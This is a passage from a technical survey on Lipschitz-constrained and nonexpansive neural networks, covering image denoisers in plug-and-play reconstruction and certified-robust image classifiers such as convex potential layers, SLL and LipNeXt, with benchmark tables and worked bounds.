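The new denoiser scores 0.89, 0.94 and 0.91 dB below unconstrained DnCNN at the three noise levels, while D-FBS scores 3.51, 3.18 and 2.65 dB below it. On greyscale photographs of buildings, where fine repeated structures matter more, the new denoiser scores 1.8 to 2.4 dB below DnCNN.

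Simply normalising the filters of DnCNN works badly. At noise level 15, the normalised network improves the noisy image by only 0.23 dB. On Kodak24, another set of colour photographs, it falls 11.26 dB short of the unconstrained network at noise level 25. This is probably because layers with norms of at most 1 each weaken most signals, so little useful information reaches the end of a long chain. Symmetric residual blocks avoid this because the skip connection transmits the signal at full strength.

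Constraints can also help at noise levels outside the training range. *From the Gradient-Step Denoiser to the Proximal Denoiser* (2025) compares two versions of the same network, one trained with an additional penalty on its Lipschitz constant. The penalised version does slightly worse for noise levels up to 50, the range used in training. But its PSNR varies less between samples of random noise, and it produces fewer artefacts when the noise is very strong. Above a noise level of about 100, it also has the higher PSNR. The comparison is a rare test of something close to sensitivity, although only for random noise.

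### Guarantees that hold part of the input fixed

Some recent denoisers described as nonexpansive have a weaker guarantee than the term suggests, because the proof varies one copy of the image while holding another fixed.

Each layer in Shukla and Nair's network mixes the current estimate $x$ with the original noisy image $y$ to get $(1 - \alpha)x + \alpha y$, where $\alpha$ is learned and lies between 0 and 1. It then applies soft wavelet shrinkage to the fine details, followed by a convolution. The mixing step multiplies differences in $x$ by $1 - \alpha$, so the convolution may stretch distances by a factor of almost $1/(1-\alpha)$ without making the layer expansive in $x$.

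The proof keeps $y$ the same for both inputs, but $y$ also changes when someone denoises a slightly different image. If the input changes by $\delta$ and $\alpha = \tfrac12$ in every layer, the convolution can double the distance between two mixtures, and the bound grows to $2\delta$ after one layer, $3\delta$ after two and $31\delta$ after all 30. This calculation is not in the paper, and a trained network may stay far below the bound. But the proof does not establish the paper's claim that an input perturbation never changes the output by more than its own size.

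Sinha, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Trainable Nonexpansive Denoisers for Contractive Image Reconstruction*, separate the two roles of the image more explicitly. Their denoiser replaces each pixel with a weighted mean of pixels up to seven rows and columns away. A small network computes the weights from a *reference image* $\xi$, giving high weights to pixels whose surroundings look similar. For a fixed $\xi$, denoising is just multiplication by a matrix $A(\xi)$:

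$$D(x;\xi) = A(\xi)\,x.$$

A correction step makes this matrix symmetric. Its entries are also nonnegative and each row sums to 1, so its spectral norm is 1. The denoiser is therefore nonexpansive in $x$ for a fixed reference.

If the noisy image is its own reference, the output is $A(x)x$. As with Perona–Malik diffusion, the output's norm cannot exceed the input's, but two inputs are multiplied by different matrices, so their outputs may be farther apart than the inputs. The denoising tests also use the version without the symmetry correction, which need not be nonexpansive even for a fixed reference. The good denoising results therefore do not show how much requiring full nonexpansiveness would reduce denoising quality.

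### Plug-and-play reconstruction

Plug-and-play methods reconstruct an image from indirect measurements $y = Kx + \text{noise}$, where $K$ describes, for example, a blur or a scanner. They start from an estimate $x$ and repeat two steps:

1. Move the estimate towards agreement with the data, $z = x - \tau K^\top(Kx - y)$.
2. Denoise the result, $x_{\text{new}} = D(z)$.

In classical regularisation, the second step is a proximal operator. Plug-and-play replaces it with a trained denoiser, which can use what it has learned about natural images. The same denoiser works with many different $K$, so each blur or scanner doesn't need its own network.

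The loop repeatedly feeds the denoiser images unlike its training images, and small errors can accumulate. For example, suppose an image has two pixels and $K$ measures only their mean. The first step then never changes the difference between the pixels, so only the denoiser controls it.

- If $D$ enlarges the difference by 10%, it grows by a factor of about 117 over 50 iterations, and the data never correct it.
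- If $D$ swaps the two pixels, it is nonexpansive, but the estimate alternates between two images forever.
- If $D$ is averaged, for example 10% identity and 90% swapping, the alternation dies out. Each iteration multiplies the difference by $-0.8$, leaving about 11% of it after ten iterations.

If the first step has a suitable length and the loop has a fixed point, an averaged denoiser therefore ensures convergence, whereas one that is only nonexpansive may not. Convergence can still be slow. With an averaging parameter of 0.989, as in the earlier chain of ten blocks, a denoiser could need about 200 iterations to reduce the difference between the two pixels to 1% of its initial value.

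Sherry and colleagues demonstrated the effect by applying each denoiser repeatedly to its own output. DnCNN had matched the nonexpansive network after a single application, but it diverged when applied repeatedly, while the averaged network converged. They then used the averaged network to remove motion blur from a noisy photograph, with $\tau = 1/\|K\|_2^2$. The iterations converged, as the theory predicts.

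An unconstrained denoiser may do well if one stops iterating early. In deblurring tests at two low noise levels, *Convergent Primal-Dual Plug-and-Play Image Restoration* (2025) reports that DRUNet, a strong unconstrained network, gave better results after eight iterations than a firmly nonexpansive denoiser. With more iterations, DRUNet became unstable and produced strong artefacts, while the constrained denoiser remained stable and gave better results. It is hard to know when to stop without the clean image for comparison.

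How well a denoiser removes noise in a single pass poorly predicts how well it works inside an iterative algorithm. On CBSD68, Restormer beats Shukla and Nair's denoiser by about 1.1 dB at removing noise. But when they used both to double the resolution of blurred images from the same data set, their denoiser reached 25.61 dB and Restormer 24.51 dB.

### Hard and soft constraints in the loop

A popular compromise penalises large slopes of the denoiser at the training images but does not limit them elsewhere. The *gradient-step denoiser* instead defines its correction as the gradient of a learned energy, so one can prove convergence by showing that an energy decreases, rather than by relying on nonexpansiveness.

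Sinha and colleagues compared these approaches on ten colour images. The deblurring figures are averages over nine blurs with noise of 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. The superresolution figures are averages over three scale factors and two noise levels.

| Denoiser | Constraint | Deblurring | Superresolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-step DRUNet | learned energy | 29.09 dB | 25.35 dB |
| CoCo-DRUNet, in its better loop | penalty at training images | 28.61 dB | 25.20 dB |
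| Sinha and colleagues | nonexpansive for a fixed reference | 28.29 dB | 24.95 dB |
| LipDSNN | Lipschitz-constrained network | 26.43 dB | 23.91 dB |
| Total variation | convex regulariser | 26.26 dB | 24.07 dB |

The Lipschitz-constrained network hardly improves on total variation for deblurring and does slightly worse for superresolution. The network with the weaker, fixed-reference guarantee scores only 0.3 dB below the penalised network.

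The penalty does not ensure stability away from the training images. In one superresolution example, Sinha and colleagues found that two methods with penalised denoisers became unstable despite their stated convergence guarantees. With a different loop, CoCo-DRUNet reached 19.64 dB when enlarging noisy images fourfold, below the 20.33 dB of bicubic interpolation.

Sinha and colleagues avoid this by updating the reference image for about 20 iterations and then freezing it. After that, each iteration is a *contraction*, meaning that it brings any two estimates closer by at least a fixed factor. The matrix $A(\xi)$ preserves the size only of constant images, and the data step shrinks those because every realistic $K$ responds to overall brightness. The loop therefore converges to the same image from any starting point. The iterations are slow, at about 0.94 seconds each even with stored weights.

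Convergence is again different from stability with respect to the data. If an iteration shrinks distances by a factor $\theta < 1$, then for the loop above a change of size $\delta$ in the measurements moves the limit by at most

$$\frac{\tau\,\|K\|_2}{1 - \theta}\,\delta.$$

With $\tau = \|K\|_2 = 1$ and $\theta = 0.99$, the bound is $100\,\delta$. A denoiser that is only averaged may have no such $\theta$, so convergence alone gives no bound. In the method of Sinha and colleagues, the frozen reference also depends on the measurements, and the proof does not cover that dependence.

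### Are unconstrained networks unstable in practice?

Denoisers can be unstable even when the perturbation is not adversarial. Shukla and Nair show examples in which mild JPEG compression, at 90% quality, noticeably worsens Restormer's denoising. Storing colour at a lower resolution than brightness has a similar effect on DnCNN. Their own denoiser changes less in both cases. These perturbations are realistic, but a drop in PSNR does not measure how far the output moved relative to the change in the input. The drop may also occur partly because the networks never learned to handle compression.

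Deliberate attacks on image reconstruction have produced conflicting findings. In *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction and the potential costs of AI* (2020), Antun and colleagues found nearly invisible perturbations that caused medical imaging networks to reconstruct images with severe artefacts. In *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks – Robustness Included?* (2022), Genzel, Macdonald and März attacked both networks and total variation minimisation, and found standard networks about as resilient as total variation minimisation.

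The two studies differ in what they compare. A network's output may change a lot because the measurements contain little information about some part of the image, so any method that recovers this part accurately must magnify errors in the data. Attacking a classical method on the same problem shows how much of the sensitivity comes from the problem itself.

The noise used in training also matters, as a calculation with a single number shows. Suppose the measurement is $y = 0.01x$ plus noise, and $x$ varies around zero with standard deviation 1. A linear reconstruction multiplies $y$ by some factor, and the factor with the smallest mean squared error is

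$$\frac{0.01}{0.0001 + s^2},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the noise in the training data. Without noise the factor is 100, with $s = 0.01$ it is 50, and with $s = 0.1$ it is about 1. The same architecture can thus learn a very sensitive or a very stable reconstruction, depending on its training data. Genzel and colleagues added noise during training for this reason, so their networks and those that Antun and colleagues attacked had learned under different conditions.

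Pure denoising has no such built-in conflict. If the measurement is $x$ plus noise, the best factor is $1/(1 + s^2)$, which never exceeds 1. A denoiser therefore has less need to magnify perturbations than a network that reconstructs an image from incomplete data, so findings about one may not apply to the other.

Even the favourable result does not establish nonexpansiveness. Total variation denoising is nonexpansive, but for general measurements this is guaranteed only for the predicted data, so a network that matches total variation may still magnify perturbations.

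## Image classifiers built from stable layers

A Lipschitz bound on a classifier's scores gives every image a radius within which the predicted label provably stays the same. Researchers have built classifiers with such bounds from the symmetric residual block and its successors. The best now certify most CIFAR-10 test images against small perturbations, but fewer than half of ImageNet images.

### From a score margin to a certified radius

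Let $F(x)$ be the list of class scores for an image $x$, and let $L$ be an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of $F$. The *margin* $M(x)$ is the gap between the highest score and the second highest. An input perturbation $\delta$ changes the scores by some vector $e$ with $\|e\|_2 \le L\|\delta\|_2$. The winner's lead over another class $j$ changes by the difference of two entries of $e$, which is at most $\sqrt2\,\|e\|_2$. This worst case occurs when the winner's score falls by as much as the other one rises. The winner therefore stays ahead as long as $\|\delta\|_2$ is below the *certified radius*

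$$r(x) = \frac{M(x)}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

Suppose a network with $L = 1$ gives an image the scores 0.90 for "cat", 0.56 for "dog" and lower scores for every other class. The margin is 0.34, so no perturbation shorter than $0.34/\sqrt2 \approx 0.24$ can change the label. Computing this bound takes one pass through the network.

A large margin doesn't guarantee stability without a bound on the Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues plot the margin around one CIFAR-10 image for two networks. The Lipschitz-bounded network has a certified radius of about 0.24. An ordinary 56-layer residual network has a margin of 10.2 at the image, but the margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07, so the network's Lipschitz constant must be at least 100. Multiplying all scores by 10 doesn't increase the certified radius, because it multiplies both $M$ and $L$ by 10.

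*Certified accuracy* at radius $\varepsilon$ is the share of test images that the network labels correctly with a certified radius of at least $\varepsilon$. Both conditions are needed because a wrong label can also have a large certified radius. For pixel values between 0 and 1, the usual radii on CIFAR-10 are 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, or about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42. A perturbation of length 36/255 can change one colour value by 36 grey levels, or all 3,072 values by 0.65 grey levels each.

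The certificate is valid only if $L$ is not underestimated. Power iteration can underestimate a spectral norm, which makes the radius too large. Brau and colleagues therefore recommend methods that approach the norm from above, such as Gram iteration. They also describe a case in which flaws in a certification program led it to certify 98.42% of the MNIST test images at radius 1.58, although attacks succeeded within that radius.

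### The first diffusion-like classifiers

Ruthotto and Haber built classifiers from stable blocks in 2018 but did not compute certificates. They compared the diffusion-like design, made of symmetric blocks, with their second-order network and a *Hamiltonian* network, which alternates between two groups of channels, using each to update the other. One test used STL-10, a set of 13,000 colour photographs in ten classes, with 4,000 for training and 8,000 for testing.

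| Design | STL-10 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-like | 77.0% | 88.5% | 64.8% |
| Hamiltonian | 78.3% | 89.3% | 64.9% |
| Second-order | 74.3% | 89.2% | 65.4% |

Ruthotto and Haber cite adversarial examples as a reason to want stable networks, but all these accuracies were measured on clean images. The accuracies show that a classifier is still usable when the two filters in each block are tied together, but they don't measure its robustness.

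The stability theorem doesn't cover the tested networks. Each block divides the filtered channels at a pixel by their joint size before applying ReLU, and the two steps together are not monotone. For example, with two channels and no learned scale factors, changing the values from $(1, -1)$ to $(1.1, -1.2)$ raises the first value but lowers its activation from 0.71 to 0.68. The inner product in the proof can then have the wrong sign, and two signals can move apart.

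### Attacking a nonexpansive classifier

Sherry and colleagues attacked their classifier. They trained three networks on CIFAR-10: their own network of symmetric blocks, a residual network with the same layout but independent outer filters, and a copy of that residual network trained with *adversarial training*, which replaces the training images with attacked versions. The symmetric network had 254,810 parameters and the other two had 497,290 each.

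The attack starts from a random perturbation within a ball of radius $\varepsilon$. It then takes 100 steps, each in the direction that most increases the classification loss, and moves the perturbation back into the ball whenever a step takes it outside. Sherry and colleagues repeated this for a range of radii and averaged the accuracy.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Average accuracy under attack |
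|---|---|---|
| Ordinary residual network | 90.2% | 14.2% |
| Symmetric blocks | 84.2% | 23.4% |
| Residual network with adversarial training | 90.1% | 30.4% |

The symmetric blocks improved robustness even though training included no attacked images. Adversarial training improved it more, with almost no loss of clean accuracy, but each update required seven attack steps, so training took about eight times as much computation.

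Sherry and colleagues note that accuracy falls about equally fast with $\varepsilon$ for the two more robust networks. They attribute nearly all of the 7-point gap between these networks to the difference in clean accuracy, which they give as 6.9 points. By their own figures, the difference is 5.9 points, which still explains most of the gap but leaves more of it unexplained.

These results are for one attack, so they are upper bounds on robust accuracy. The classifier has no useful certificate because some of its layers are unconstrained. Increasing the margin beyond 0.1 also doesn't reduce its training loss. If the bound for the whole classifier were 8, as in the earlier example, a margin of 0.1 would certify a radius of only 0.009.

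### Convex potential layers and their successors

A certified classifier needs a bound on every layer. Meunier and colleagues supplied the central component with their *convex potential layer*,

$$x \mapsto x - \frac{2}{\|K\|_2^2}\,K^\top\,\mathrm{ReLU}(Kx + b).$$

This is the symmetric residual block with the largest permitted step, named after the convex function whose gradient is the correction.

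If $K$ has a single row, the layer folds space along the plane $Kx + b = 0$. It leaves points on one side where they are and reflects points on the other side across the plane. Distances between points on the same side don't change. With several rows, the largest factor by which $K$ stretches a vector determines the step size for all of them. If $K$ has two orthogonal rows of lengths 3 and 1, both get the factor $2/9$, although the second could have a factor of 2.

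SLL, a layer that Araujo and colleagues proposed in 2023, gives each row its own factor. It replaces $\|K\|_2^2$ with a diagonal matrix $D$ whose entries are

$$D_{ii} = \sum_j \big|KK^\top\big|_{ij}\,\frac{q_j}{q_i},$$

with learned positive weights $q_i$. In the example, $D$ has the entries 9 and 1, so each row gets its full step. These sums are always large enough that $D - KK^\top$ has no negative eigenvalues, which makes the layer nonexpansive without any power iteration. AOL applies the same kind of rescaling to a plain linear layer, without a skip connection.

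BRO, a layer from 2025, can be read as a convex potential layer without the activation. Removing the activation turns the fold into a reflection, which preserves all distances. BRO computes such reflections for several filters at once, and a separate activation function then supplies the nonlinearity.

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, report that convex potential, SLL and AOL layers also end up nearly orthogonal after training, and so nearly preserve distances. A denoiser is supposed to shrink differences between inputs, but in a classifier this shrinking reduces the achievable margin while the Lipschitz bound in the denominator of the certified radius stays the same.

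### LipNeXt

LipNeXt goes further and uses only layers that preserve distances, apart from the activation and the final pooling and scoring. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel, with wraparound at the image borders, preserves all distances only if its filter has exactly one nonzero weight, equal to $1$ or $-1$. Such a convolution shifts the image and possibly flips its sign. LipNeXt therefore has no convolutions. Each block shifts some channels by one pixel in each direction, leaves the rest in place, and mixes the channels at each pixel with orthogonal matrices. It has no skip connection because orthogonal matrices preserve the signal's strength without one.

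LipNeXt's activation function takes the absolute value of some channels and leaves the others unchanged. Between suitable orthogonal matrices, it sorts pairs of numbers. For one pair, the matrix is the Haar transform, and replacing the wavelet coefficient $d$ with $|d|$ before transforming back gives the maximum and minimum. The symmetric block with $K = (-1\;\;1)$ computes the same function, so LipNeXt still uses an operation that the block can perform, even though it has dropped the block's form.

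Ordinary training steps would destroy orthogonality. Hu and colleagues instead multiply each matrix by a small rotation, $\exp(A)$ with $A^\top = -A$, and approximate it by $I + A + \tfrac12A^2$ when $A$ is small enough. For a rotation by 0.03 radians, this approximation stretches vectors by about one part in ten million. Over 10,000 updates the error could add up to 0.1%, so the program restores exact orthogonality once per pass through the training data.

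The table gives results on CIFAR-10 as Hu and colleagues report them. The last row adds training images from a generative model.

| Network | Parameters | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convex potential layers | 236 million | 78.5% | 64.4% | 48.0% | 33.0% |
| SLL | 236 million | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
| AOL | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
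| LipNeXt, small | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt, larger | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| LipNeXt, generated data | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

BRONet and the small LipNeXt give the fairest comparison of architectures because they are about the same size. Their clean accuracy is nearly equal, but LipNeXt's certified accuracy is 0.6, 2.0 and 3.4 points higher at the three radii. Without generated data, AOL and SLL still have higher certified accuracy at the largest radius. Enlarging LipNeXt without adding data raises clean accuracy but lowers certified accuracy at the two larger radii, a drop that Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

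This approach used to be weak on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of photographs. LipNeXt, with two billion parameters, reaches 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at radius 36/255. BRONet, with 86 million parameters, certified 37.6%, or 40.7% with generated training images, so LipNeXt improves on the best earlier result by only half a point. The improvement is much larger at radius 1, from 14.2% for the earlier LiResNet to 22.4% for LipNeXt. Width seems to matter more than depth. In tests on 400 of the classes, also at radius 1, quadrupling the width raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%, while quadrupling the depth from 32 to 128 layers raised it only from 26.2% to 26.8%.

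### Proofs against attacks

Unconstrained networks with adversarial training still appear more robust than networks built from stable layers when tested with attacks. Brau and colleagues report that the best result on CIFAR-10 is 74% accuracy under attack, from a network trained on 300 million generated images.

That 74% is not directly comparable with the table. In that test, every colour value may change by up to 8/255, so the perturbation can have a Euclidean length of up to 1.74, about four times the table's largest radius of 108/255. However, a perturbation within that radius may change a single colour value by up to 108 grey levels, while the test allows at most 8. The 74% is also an upper bound on robust accuracy, whereas certified accuracy is a lower bound.

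Even so, certified networks do not seem to have caught up. They come with a proof, but their measured robustness is lower. Adversarial training, however, is limited by the computation it needs. The 74% result took more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations, and a trend fitted to such results predicts that reaching a plateau of about 90% would take around $10^{30}$.

### Where the accuracy goes

Stable classifiers usually lose some clean accuracy, and Sherry and colleagues suggest that their network may be less expressive. The Lipschitz constraint alone cannot explain the loss, because if a classifier's scores have a finite Lipschitz constant $L$, dividing them all by $L$ makes the classifier nonexpansive without changing the label of any image. However, a particular architecture may be unable to represent the rescaled classifier.

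Part of the drop in accuracy comes from training. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, converts scores into probabilities and penalises low confidence in the correct class. Suppose a correctly classified image lies 0.5 from the nearest decision boundary. With $L = 1$ its margin is at most $0.5\sqrt2 \approx 0.71$, which for two classes means a confidence of at most 67%. The penalty is still fairly large, so training continues to widen the margin, to the detriment of images that are still on the wrong side of the boundary. With $L = 32$, the same image could have a margin of 22.6 and a confidence of almost 100%.

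To control this, recent work applies cross-entropy to modified scores,

$$\frac{F(x) - m\,e_y}{t},$$

where $e_y$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The *offset* $m$ demands a lead for the correct class, with $m = \sqrt2\,L\varepsilon$ as a typical choice for a target radius $\varepsilon$. The *temperature* $t$ sets how quickly a larger margin stops paying off. A higher temperature improves certified accuracy at large radii and lowers clean accuracy.

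Chiron and colleagues observe that dividing the scores by $t$ has the same effect on the loss as dividing $L$ by $t$, so one can tune $L$ instead. Their method, Lipschitz scaling training (LiST), tunes $L$ automatically using *calibration*. A network is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. After each epoch, LiST finds the temperature $T$ that would best calibrate the network on held-out images, and replaces $L$ with $L/T$. An overconfident network with $L = 40$ and $T = 1.25$ continues training with $L = 32$. In their experiment, four different starting values of $L$ led to the same final value.

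One of their results supports the view that much of the loss is avoidable. A network trained with $L = 32$ was well calibrated and much more accurate than one trained with $L = 1$. Calibrating the finished 1-Lipschitz network by rescaling required a factor of only about 1.85, and rescaling after training can't change its labels or certified radii. Calibration is a sensible way to choose $L$, but it doesn't show that the resulting balance between accuracy and robustness suits a given use. Chiron and colleagues keep the offset as a separate setting for adjusting that balance.

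The ImageNet results for LipNeXt are perhaps the clearest evidence that the training objective affects clean accuracy. Hu and colleagues trained the same two-billion-parameter architecture for two target radii. Clean accuracy was 57.0% when the network was trained for radius 36/255 and 41.0% when it was trained for radius 1. Both networks have the same kinds of layers and the same Lipschitz bound, so the 16-point difference comes from the training objective. The loss may also have affected the results of the experiment by Sherry and colleagues, since they chose its margin setting by testing the ordinary residual network, not the nonexpansive one.

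Better losses cannot remove the trade-off. If two images with different labels are 0.6 apart, no classifier can be correct on both with a radius of 0.4, because the balls of that radius around them overlap. Where images are far enough apart that the balls don't overlap, a lack of data is more likely to be the limit. Adding generated images to the training of the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt raised its clean accuracy from 85.0% to 88.2%, and its certified accuracy at 108/255 from 43.3% to 54.9%. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy, so each further gain of that size would require twice as much data.

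### Certificates for every pixel

*Semantic segmentation* assigns a label to each pixel, such as "road" or "pedestrian". Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, extend the certified radius to this task. Each pixel $i$ has its own radius $r_i$, but an attacker has only one perturbation for the whole image. Since the scores of different pixels are separate parts of the output, changing the labels of a set of pixels requires a perturbation of length at least

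$$\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i r_i^2},$$

where the sum runs over that set. To bound the damage, one sorts the pixels by radius and adds up the squares, smallest first, until they exceed $\varepsilon^2$. With radii of 0.03, 0.04 and 0.1 and a perturbation of length 0.05, at most two of the three labels can change.

Massena and colleagues compare this with *randomised smoothing*, which adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes a majority vote of the network's predictions. Its guarantees hold only with high probability. On Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, their network had a certified pixel accuracy of 81.80% at radius 0.1 and took about 0.1 seconds per image. Smoothing an unconstrained network with 80 copies reached 83.13% but took about a minute. At radius 0.17, their network reached 77.34% and smoothing reached 84.84%.

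The method is fast enough to compute certificates for live video, but the guarantees are modest. A perturbation of length 0.1, spread evenly over all the colour values of a 1,024 by 1,024 image, changes each value by about 0.014 grey levels. At this radius, the certificate for polyps in endoscopy images guarantees only that the network misses no more than 61% of the polyp pixels. The method assumes that an attacker can produce any change in the scores that the Lipschitz bound allows, so the true worst case may be much better than the certificate guarantees.

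### A stable denoiser before an unstable classifier

Putting a nonexpansive denoiser $D$ in front of a classifier requires no change to the classifier, but the product bound shows only that the Lipschitz constant of the combination is no larger than the bound for the classifier alone. For some perturbations, stability does not improve. For example, total variation denoising leaves any change in overall brightness intact, so a classifier that is too sensitive to brightness remains just as sensitive.

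Certified radii behave the same way. If the classifier's label is constant within a distance $r$ of the denoised image $D(x)$, the combined system's label is constant within $r$ of $x$. The denoiser can move the image away from a decision boundary or closer to one. A denoiser that is only norm stable may shrink the radius. With a gain of 18, as in the two-pixel Perona–Malik example, the guaranteed radius falls to $r/18$. A denoiser that shrinks all distances by a factor of 4 would raise it to $4r$, but it would also bring images of different classes four times closer together, and typically closer to the decision boundary too.

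In 2018 Guo and colleagues proposed a defence that drops random pixels from an image and fills them in by total variation minimisation before classifying it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke it the same year. Their attack works because a denoised image looks much like the original. The attacker finds a change that would fool the classifier at the denoised image, then applies it to the original as if the denoiser weren't there. Brau and colleagues report the same pattern for denoising front ends in general.

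The objection is therefore correct for a denoiser that runs once, but a denoiser can be useful inside randomised smoothing. Let $p$ be the share of noisy copies that the classifier assigns to a class, and let $\Psi^{-1}$ be the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Brau and colleagues explain that $\Psi^{-1}(p)$, as a function of the image, has a Lipschitz constant of at most $1/\sigma$ for noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, however unstable the classifier is. If the two leading classes have shares $p_A$ and $p_B$, the certified radius is

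$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Psi^{-1}(p_A) - \Psi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

An ordinary classifier performs poorly on images with added noise, so Salman and colleagues (2020) put a denoiser in front of it. If the denoiser raises the top class's share of the predictions from 90% to 99%, with the rest going to the runner-up, the certified radius for $\sigma = 0.25$ grows from 0.32 to 0.58. The guarantee comes from the averaging, so the denoiser must be accurate but needs no stability proof of its own.
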